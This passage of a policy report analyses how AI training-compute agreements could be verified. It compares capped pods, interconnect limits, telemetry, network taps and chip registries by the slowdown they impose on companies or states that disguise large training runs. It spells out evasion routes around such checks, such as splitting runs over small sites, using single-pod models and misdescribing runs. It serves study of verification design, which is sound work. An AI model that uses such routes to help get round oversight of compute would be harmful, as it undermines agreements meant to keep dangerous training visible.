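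The design divides a data center into pods just large enough to serve the biggest model the agreement allows. In the example, each pod is a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs serving a model with 6 trillion parameters, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Fable. A device limits each pod's outside link to 1 Gbps in each direction. A router sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, which makes it hard for pods to pass data to one another.

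Lucid considers an evader who trains a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion parameters. No pod can hold the model during training, so several pods have to share each replica and pass every token's intermediate results between them. The appendix gives this lower bound:

penalty ≥ training speed × 2 × (pods per replica − 1) × bytes per crossing ÷ (useful share × bandwidth)

Training speed is the number of tokens per second that one pod could train on without restrictions. Each token crosses every boundary between pods twice, once forward and once backward. The useful share is the fraction of incoming data that reaches a pod able to use it.

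In one of Lucid's most cautious cases, a pod could train on 12,000 tokens per second, 16 pods share a replica, and each crossing takes 8,192 bytes after fourfold compression. One-sixteenth of the data reaches the right place, and the link carries 125 million bytes per second. The bound is then

12,000 × 2 × 15 × 8,192 ÷ (1/16 × 125,000,000) ≈ 377

This agrees with the appendix, which rounds to 370. Lucid's central estimates for low-communication training are higher, from 1,500 to about 8,000, because they assume less compression or less usable memory. The appendix also reports a bound of about 140 if two unproven techniques worked, and its summary gives only a lower bound of 100 for the penalty.

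The appendix assumes the rack peaks at 720 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, which looks too high. Rahman lists 162 × 10^15 for the same rack at 16-bit precision, which implies about 324 × 10^15 at 8-bit if halving the precision doubles the speed, as it does for the H100. A slower rack loses less by waiting, so using this lower figure reduces the bound from 377 to about 170.

The bound also falls quickly as the evader's model gets smaller. If that model is only twice as large as the one the pods serve, four pods can hold a replica. With the other assumptions unchanged, the formula then gives a bound of about 74, or 33 with the slower rack speed.

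Lucid's most important assumption concerns how the data center assigns pods to routers. If that assumption is wrong, the bound for the 60-trillion-parameter model could fall to about 25, or 11 with the slower rack. Lucid therefore recommends that auditors control the assignment and regularly re-randomize it. A verifier who cannot guarantee this should use the lower figures.

### Why one estimate is 3 and another is 350

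Rahman's estimate of about 3 and Lucid's of 350 are both based on low-communication training over slow links. If Rahman's figures for chip speed apply to both cases, the two also allow almost the same bandwidth relative to computing power, so bandwidth does not explain the difference.

| | Rahman's run at 10^25 FLOP | Lucid's example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per site or pod | 16 | 72 |
| Bandwidth per H100-equivalent | 6.3 Mbps | 6.1 Mbps |
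| Parameters in the model | 160 billion | 60 trillion |
| Sites or pods needed to hold one replica | 1 | 16 to 36 |
| Penalty | About 3 | 350 or more |

Rahman's sites each hold a whole replica of the model, so they can train alone for many steps and exchange only occasional updates. Epoch AI's extrapolated learning penalty of 6 for 10,000 replicas assumes the same arrangement. Lucid's pods cannot hold the model, so data has to cross the slow links for every token. The earlier example of a model split between two small sites had the same problem and ran about 27 times slower.

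Rahman's simulator supports the same conclusion when a replica is too large for one site. In its 10^26 run, each replica spans two sites, and the chip-time penalty is about 180. Memory per pod therefore matters as much as bandwidth.

It also determines which models escape. Serving a model at 8-bit precision takes about one byte per parameter, plus working space, but Lucid assumes that training takes at least eight bytes per parameter. A pod built to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters could therefore train one with about 1.7 trillion using GPU memory alone, or 3.8 trillion if it also used the rack's server memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit only in the second case.

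A model that fits in one pod avoids most of the penalty. At 40 percent of peak speed, a single rack would reach the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three months without sending any training data outside. Lucid excludes such models from its claim, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside a pod. It says the cap would still prevent these workloads from using many pods efficiently, but gives no figure. The results for low-communication training suggest the penalty could be modest.

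As algorithms improve, a pod of a given size will be able to train more capable models. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of model size, so shrinking a model from 60 trillion parameters to 3.8 trillion cuts its compute about 250-fold. If training efficiency triples each year, a model of the smaller size could match today's larger one after about five years, or after about three if efficiency grows sixfold each year. The verifier would have to shrink the pods over time, while operators would want larger ones to serve larger models.

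### Checking the work instead of slowing it

Telemetry classification, as in Rahman and Tajdari's detector, can cover a model that fits in one pod, whereas a bandwidth cap cannot. It imposes a penalty of at least 1/f, but f is unknown for a large data center, as is any further slowdown needed to avoid detection.

Network taps copy the data passing through a cable so that a verifier can compare it with the operator's declared work. In recomputation, a separate trusted cluster repeats a sample of that work and checks that the results match. Baker and colleagues think such devices could be added to existing chips. But researchers still need a reliable way to confirm, from the intercepted data, that a cluster ran only what its operator declared. Someone would also have to build trusted clusters that both sides could secure.

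In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device for the links between a data center and the outside world that computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passes through. The operator keeps the original data, and the verifier can later demand any part of it and check it against the hash. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

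A tap on the data center's outside links aims to prevent the operator from getting a hidden run's results out unnoticed, but it would not directly stop the run. The penalty is therefore all or nothing, since a model that cannot leave the data center is of little use to the evader, while one that gets out has lost no quality. Taps on the links between chips could let the verifier examine the training itself. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that a tap at one level of the network between chips can miss traffic that stays at lower levels, so coverage depends on where the verifier places the tap.

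The penalty from recomputation depends on how much work the checks leave unexplained. If that share were 6 percent, the error that Dean and Larsen consider achievable for audited compute logs, a disguised run on the same chips would take at least 17 times as long. Nobody has shown that taps and recomputation can reduce the unexplained share to 6 percent in a large data center.

### What honest operators would pay

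Petrie and Aarne offer a rough guide to what AI developers would accept. Safeguards that raise costs by 1 to 2 percent might be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation required them, and 20 percent with strong support from top leaders. None of the designs here has a measured cost to compare with these figures.

Interconnect limits look like the cheapest design. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple monitoring software would take a few person-weeks to deploy and need no new hardware, though a version that an operator couldn't falsify would cost more. The limits interfere with some permitted work. In the prototype, generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of 0.7 MB/s, so a busier image service could exceed the 1 MB/s limit.

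Loading a model is a larger problem. Copying Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days at Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mbps, so they would allow short periods of fast transfer, perhaps once every 48 hours. Loading a 6-trillion-parameter model would still take about 13 hours under Lucid's looser cap of 1 Gbps. The verifier would also have to supervise every exception made for loading.

Lucid's design requires more changes to the service. Pods could only answer inference requests, so web searches, code execution and other tools would have to run elsewhere. Developers could no longer fine-tune models or debug software freely inside the pods. Lucid calls this the most burdensome requirement but predicts that most inference services would need only modest reengineering.

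That may be optimistic for long conversations. Operators normally save the intermediate results from earlier turns so the chips don't have to process those turns again. With random routing, the next turn usually reaches a different pod, which must process the whole conversation. For ten turns of equal length, the pods would process 5.5 times as much input text. The effect on total cost depends on how much of the work is processing input, but it could easily exceed 20 percent for AI agents that take many steps.

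Network taps shift the burden to storage and recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues note that when a service streams its answer, each token can carry about 200 bytes of formatting. At Lucid's estimate of 100,000 output tokens per second for a fully loaded rack, that comes to about 1.7 terabytes per rack per day. A data center with 100,000 GPUs would store up to 2.4 petabytes a day for as long as the agreement required. Sending several tokens together would reduce this considerably. Operators would also have to make their software reproducible, because an honest computation could look like a violation if repeating it gave slightly different results.

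### The designs side by side

The penalties below are for chip time or hardware cost, except for the 1.3, which counts operations. They include the corrections above.

| Design | Runs it covers | Penalty | Evidence for the penalty | Cost to honest operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster registration | Runs split among small sites | 1.3 at 10^24 FLOP, about 3 at 10^25 | Rahman's simulation, extrapolated from small experiments | Low by Rahman's judgment, but higher with newer chips |
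| Registration with a memory limit | The same runs, mainly between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP | About 4.5 at 10^25 | The same simulation | Low by Rahman's judgment |
| Interconnect limits | Pretraining across pods in declared data centers | About 16 to 100 | Calculations, plus a four-GPU test of detection | A few person-weeks for simple software, plus exceptions for loading models |
| Capped pods with random routing | Pretraining of models too large for one pod | 170 to 377 for a model ten times larger, 33 to 74 for one twice as large, and 11 to 25 if pod assignment fails | Lucid's AI-generated appendix | Redesigned services and repeated processing |
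| Telemetry classification | Training on monitored GPUs | Unknown | Detection tests on up to eight GPUs | False alarms and tamper-resistant readings |
| Network taps with recomputation | Undeclared work in declared data centers | At least 17 if 6 percent of the work stays unexplained | An assumed error rate | Trusted clusters, stored traffic and reproducible software |

An evader will choose whichever route has the lower penalty, so a verifier cannot multiply the penalties for declared and undeclared sites. Suppose capped pods impose a penalty of 350 in declared data centers, while small unregistered sites impose a penalty of 3. One unregistered chip contributes as much to a hidden run as about 117 declared ones. Strengthening the pods would not slow an evader who already has enough unregistered chips, so the verifier would gain more from finding those chips or limiting their memory.

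Inside a declared data center, verification designs can make up for each other's weaknesses. Capped pods are strongest against models that need many pods, while telemetry and recomputation can also work against models that fit in one. Lucid presents its design as a first phase, followed by network taps with recomputation. Until those checks are ready, an analyst should report separate penalties for models above and below the size that one pod can train.

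## How large a penalty deters companies and states

An evader has to weigh what a hidden model is worth against what it costs and what happens if the verifier finds it. Evasion is unattractive when

expected gain < extra cost + chance of detection × sanction

The extra cost of evading a law depends on whether the law permits the training run. If it permits the run but attaches duties such as reporting, the evader could have trained openly, so only the cost of the disguise counts. That cost is (F − 1) × K, where K is the cost of an honest run and F is the penalty factor. In return, the evader only avoids the trouble of reporting. If the law prohibits the run, the alternative is not to train at all, so the full cost of F × K counts, but the evader gains a model it could not otherwise have.

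For a prohibited run, the smallest penalty factor that deters is

F = (expected gain − chance of detection × sanction) ÷ K

In the table, K is $21 million, the earlier estimate of the cost of renting the chips for an honest run of 10^25 FLOP. The other inputs are invented.

| Evader | Expected gain | Chance of detection | Sanction | Penalty factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | $100 million | 30% | $100 million | 3.3 |
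| Large company | $1 billion | 50% | $1 billion | 24 |
| State | $100 billion | 50% | $20 billion | 4,300 |

No single penalty deters all three. None of the verification designs compared above imposes a penalty factor near 4,300, so cost alone would not deter this state. Raising the penalty factor by 1 adds only $21 million to its costs, while raising the chance of detection by one percentage point adds $200 million to the expected sanction.

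The condition leaves out some effects that favor the verifier. Detection before the run ends usually destroys the gain as well as triggering the sanction, and an evader that takes the penalty as a delay gets a less valuable model. But deterrence depends on how likely the evader thinks detection is, so even a good detection system won't deter evaders who haven't heard of it.

### What a hidden run would cost a company

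The table compares the hardware costs in Rahman's simulations with the effective compute they buy.

| Target (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Effective compute | Cost per 10^24 FLOP of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.2 million |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | $4.8 million |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | $180 million |

The third target costs more than 120 times as much as the second and yields only 3.3 times the effective compute. The prices are roughly double those of the chips alone because Rahman includes servers and networking. They exclude electricity, staff, premises and failed attempts, but the evader still owns the hardware afterward, so its net cost could be lower than the purchase price.

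The largest companies could afford any of these runs. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion just for fiber to connect its data centers. The most expensive run would cost $3.8 billion, or 38 percent of $10 billion, and the run at 10^25 FLOP would cost 0.3 percent. Most other firms could not afford the most expensive run.

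Maximum fines vary widely. Rahman puts the maximum under California's SB 53 at $1 million. Under the EU's limit of 3 percent of global turnover, a company with a turnover of $100 billion could be fined up to $3 billion. If it thought it had a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $300 million in the EU and $100,000 in California.

Under either law, a company has little reason to spread a run over thousands of small sites. An undisguised run of 10^26 FLOP over the same 740 days would need about 3,900 H100s, or roughly $200 million of hardware at Rahman's prices. Disguising it would cost another $3.6 billion, far more than the $1 million fine it would avoid. At 10^25 FLOP, the disguise adds about $20 million, which is more than the €15 million maximum fine for a company with a turnover below €500 million.

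A company determined to avoid these laws would more likely misdescribe a run in its own data center, where the penalty factor could be close to 1. Only the risk of being caught and punished can deter that. Large penalties matter more under a prohibition. Rahman calls the extra costs "economically unpalatable" today but thinks developers might pay them if regulation blocked their plans.

### Staff, investors and customers

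A fine may be the smallest part of what a company loses when someone exposes it. Its own staff are the most likely to do so, and the size of the fine can affect their incentive. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. At those rates, an informant would earn at most $300,000 from California's maximum fine, but $300 million to $900 million from a $3 billion fine. A larger fine would therefore also raise the chance of detection.

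Investors make large hidden purchases harder. Rahman argues that financial investigators can easily detect private companies in market economies buying hundreds of millions or billions of dollars' worth of hardware. A listed company would also have to keep the project out of its published accounts or describe it falsely. But investors want new models quickly, which raises the gain from evasion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that reputation matters to recruits and sometimes to customers. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and rival companies became more interested in that practice after a few recruits told them it was the reason. If he is right, a company exposed for disguising a training run would lose staff and sales. The effect is probably strongest for a company like Anthropic, which recruits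 on its reputation for safety, and weakest for one whose staff and customers care mainly about performance.

Outside evaluators could raise the chance of detection without relying on anyone's conscience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who sees daily work and whose career does not depend on the company is harder to mislead than an inspector who visits once a year.

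### What 60 to 90 days are worth

Anthropic's recent decisions give some idea of how long a delay AI companies consider serious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which the article attributes to the pressure to balance safety with investors' demands, though Amodei said the wait might grow. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling this delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

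The table converts these delays into the penalty factors that would cost a developer the same amount of algorithmic progress.

| Delay | Penalty factor at a threefold yearly gain | At a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 6 weeks | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 60 days | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| 90 days | 1.31 | 1.56 |

By the same conversion, a penalty factor of 4 means a delay of 9 to 15 months. A company that considers a six-week delay a serious loss should find that prohibitive, unless it has enough spare chips to offset the penalty.

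A mild rule needs only a small penalty to deter evasion. A company that evades the proposed 90-day wait, for example, gains at most 90 days. If its undisguised run would take 100 days, a disguise that slowed it by a factor of more than 1.9 on the same chips would lose more time than it saved. However, this rule restricts how a company uses a finished model, and much of that use is inference. A penalty on training would therefore do little to enforce it, and evaluators inside the company would matter more.

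### How much compute a state can hide

A state can often pay whatever a hidden run costs, so the more useful question is how much it can achieve with the chips it manages to hide:

usable covert compute = covert share × total compute ÷ penalty factor

The covert share is the fraction of the state's chips that the verifier cannot see or account for. If the covert share is 5 percent and the penalty factor is 4, the state can use the equivalent of 1.25 percent of its national total.

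Whether 1.25 percent is dangerous depends on the total. Assuming the hidden chips run at 40 percent of peak speed, the table shows how long they would take to match two undisguised training runs.

| National total (H100s) | Hidden chips | Time to match 10^25 FLOP | Time to match 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 23 days | 231 days |
| 10 million | 500,000 | 2 days | 23 days |

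The shortest times are unrealistic because a training run needs a minimum number of steps, however many chips it uses. Still, a 5 percent gap is tolerable in a country with 100,000 chips but alarming in one with 10 million, which would be about half of the world's frontier AI chips.

Halving the covert share helps the verifier exactly as much as doubling the penalty factor, so reducing the share from 5 to 1 percent is equivalent to raising the factor from 4 to 20. The penalty factor also depends on how the covert chips are housed. If a state with 1 million chips could hide all 50,000 of its covert chips in one well-connected building, it would face almost no penalty and could match a 10^26 run in 58 days. If it had to use thousands of tiny sites, with the factor of about 180 implied by Rahman's largest simulated run, the same work would take at least 28 years. Finding large hidden sites therefore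 helps the verifier more than the number of chips in them suggests.

The formula should also count covert work on declared chips. Baker and colleagues point out that small violations in declared and undeclared data centers can add up. Dean and Larsen think good auditing could reduce the share of work on declared chips that the verifier cannot explain to 6 percent. In the example, declared chips are 95 percent of the national total, so the unexplained work would equal 5.7 percent of the total, more than the 5 percent the state has hidden outright. If the same penalty factor of 4 applied to both, usable covert compute would rise from 1.25 to about 2.7 percent of the national total, and a verifier that searched only for secret sites would miss more than half of it.

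### Timely warning

A test in US nuclear law can be applied to these numbers. Other countries sometimes need American consent to reprocess used reactor fuel, which separates out the plutonium. The U.S. Code requires officials deciding on these requests to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a nuclear explosive.

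For a hidden training run, the equivalent condition is

time to detect + time to respond < time to finish the model

The penalty factor lengthens the right-hand side. The smallest factor that gives timely warning is therefore

F = (time to detect + time to respond) ÷ time the hidden chips would need without a penalty

The state with 50,000 hidden chips could match a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days without a penalty. If other countries need 120 days to detect the project and 60 to respond, the penalty must lengthen the run by a factor of at least 3.1 for them to respond before it finishes. A factor of 4 leaves them 51 days to spare. If detection takes 200 days, they need a factor of 4.5.

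Algorithmic progress raises the penalty needed for deterrence every year. If efficiency triples over the next year, the same chips will need only about 19 days for the same run, and the smallest adequate factor will rise from 3.1 to 9.3. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They think it should ensure that others understand the newest capabilities and use them to build defenses before those capabilities spread. A response could then succeed even if the hidden run finishes.

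Other responses aim to punish or stop the evader. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, withdrawal of security guarantees, abandoning the limits the evader broke, and cyber or military attacks. When the evidence is ambiguous, they would start with requests for clarification, then move to investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary pauses of suspect clusters. Those steps reduce the risk of punishing an innocent state but use up the warning time.

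The nuclear record suggests caution about how fast governments would act. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, describes 1978 to 1996 as a period of systematic dismantling, during which the United States gave some trading partners long-term advance consent. A paper from Deep Cuts, an arms-control project, describes the response to violations as probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. If an evader expects a slow or weak response, the sanction in the deterrence condition is also smaller.

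### Which violations are significant

Arms-control negotiators have long accepted that they cannot detect everything. The preface to a 1985 book on verification by Krass states that total certainty is unobtainable and asks what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) proposes three questions for judging whether a treaty is "effectively verifiable":

- Can the verifier's ability to detect and confirm violations outmatch the other side's ability to hide them?
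- Is the verification good enough, given the other side's record and the consequences of a violation?
- Can remedies reverse the damage in time?

The hardest problem for AI agreements is how to remedy a violation. Inspectors can watch a state destroy an illegal missile, but they cannot be sure that it has deleted every copy of a model. So the response to an illegal training run usually has to come before the run finishes.

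Whether a penalty is significant also depends on how much compute others can use openly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that actors with more compute will keep building stronger models and can use them for defense, so an agreement needs to govern only the frontier as it advances. On that view, 1.25 percent of a nation's compute is a small threat, because a rival with the same number of chips can openly use 80 times as much.

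If a treaty stops training at 10^24 FLOP, a hidden model equivalent to an honest run of 10^26 would have 100 times the training compute of anything its rivals could legally build. A covert run could therefore be decisive during a pause even if it would be insignificant during a race, so the strictest agreements need the smallest covert shares or the largest penalties.

### When a state would gamble

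Aarne and Petrie also model the choice facing two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both race. Keeping the agreement is the better choice when

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

Here W is the value of winning the race, on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1. d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are each worth 0.

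Their example sets the value of winning, W, at 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe, d, at 10 percent. Cheating is then worthwhile only if p is above 0.74, or odds of about 3 to 1. If W is 2 instead, the threshold falls to 0.56, or odds only slightly better than even. Raising d to 33 percent while W stays at 2 brings the threshold back to about 0.75.

The penalty factor affects p because a slower hidden run gives the cheater a smaller lead by the time its rival finds out. Aarne and Petrie expect p to stay near 0.5 if detection is quick. They do not translate a compute penalty into a value of p, so their result cannot be used to set a minimum penalty. It shows why the penalty matters most to a state that values winning highly, for which even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile.

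The inequality also implies that cheating is never worthwhile when d is above 1 − 1 ÷ W, which is 33 percent if W is 1.5. The report gives this threshold as 1 ÷ W, which is correct only when W is 2. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a real state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p in their main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, making the agreement less stable.

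Leaders' statements suggest W may be high. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A government that shares this fear about its rivals would need strong assurance before giving up the option to cheat.

### Export controls as a partial test

US restrictions on selling AI chips to China show how a country's developers behave when their hardware is worse than their competitors'. The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast links, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links. One of these, the H800, did arithmetic for AI training about as fast as the H100 but could exchange only 400 gigabytes per second with neighboring chips, compared with 900 for the H100.

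DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours. The run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about a third of the H100's peak 16-bit speed. An honest run at 40 percent of peak would be only 1.2 times faster. The H800's slower links may have slowed training by more than this, because DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, which an unrestricted developer could also have used.

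The United States tightened its chip export rules in October 2023. Aarne and Petrie write that the new definitions appear to have covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. Chinese developers were still close enough to the frontier in 2026 for the American company Cognition to build its coding model SWE-2 on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States still has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The controls may well have widened the gap, but nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without them.

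This history shows that developers will persist under a modest hardware penalty, but it is little evidence of whether they would persist under the penalty of hiding a run. DeepSeek published its methods and named its chips, and no inspector was looking for the run, so the expected sanction in the deterrence condition was zero. The handicap was also mild. The slower links reduced bandwidth by little more than half, whereas some verification designs would cut it by a factor of thousands.

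Buyers of smuggled chips were hiding purchases rather than training runs, so smuggling is better evidence about the covert share than about the penalty that would deter a disguised run. Chips entered the country despite legal restrictions, and a verifier may later fail to count any chip missing from the records.

### Whether modest penalties are enough

MIRI argues that modest penalties can work as part of a larger system. Under its proposed treaty, governments would locate most existing chips at the start, leaving few for an evader to hide. Whistleblowers and inspections would then make a distributed run "highly unlikely" to stay secret. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and other non-state evaders and moderately effective against states. Rahman rates short-notice inspections and memory limits as moderately effective against both groups.

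A penalty can reinforce inspections by forcing an evader to use more sites. Rahman cites the 18 nuclear inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out. At that rate, inspectors would make about 36 visits during a two-year run. If they choose at random among 10,000 suspicious buildings, 34 of which belong to the evader, they have about a 12 percent chance of visiting at least one of them. If a memory limit forces the evader to use 170 sites, the chance rises to 46 percent. If intelligence instead narrows the list to 1,000 buildings that include the original 34, it rises to 71 percent.

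Transformer reports that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly consider fears about decentralized training overstated, because only around a dozen companies own enough compute for frontier models and governments could easily track their chip purchases. They also expect hidden sites to need conspicuous fiber construction, but that argument is weaker now. The article's example of low-communication training is a model with 10 billion parameters, and Covenant-72B, which is seven times that size, has since been trained over ordinary internet connections.

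The opposing view is that a determined state would accept almost any penalty. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that arms-control agreements had not deterred Soviet violations and that many of these violations were militarily significant, including the development of the SS-25 missile. The account is one-sided, because the foundation was campaigning against what it saw as lax verification, but its examples concern a state that accepted political risk for military gain. Aarne and Petrie concede that proving that no secret government data centers exist would be hard, partly because governments can influence the companies that keep the records. Rahman agrees that no single countermeasure would defeat a determined state.

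Even a state willing to pay any price cannot overcome every penalty with money, because spending more helps only if the state can obtain more chips that the verifier cannot see. With 50,000 hidden H100s and a penalty factor of 20, matching an honest run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than three years. Finishing in 231 days would require 250,000 hidden H100s.
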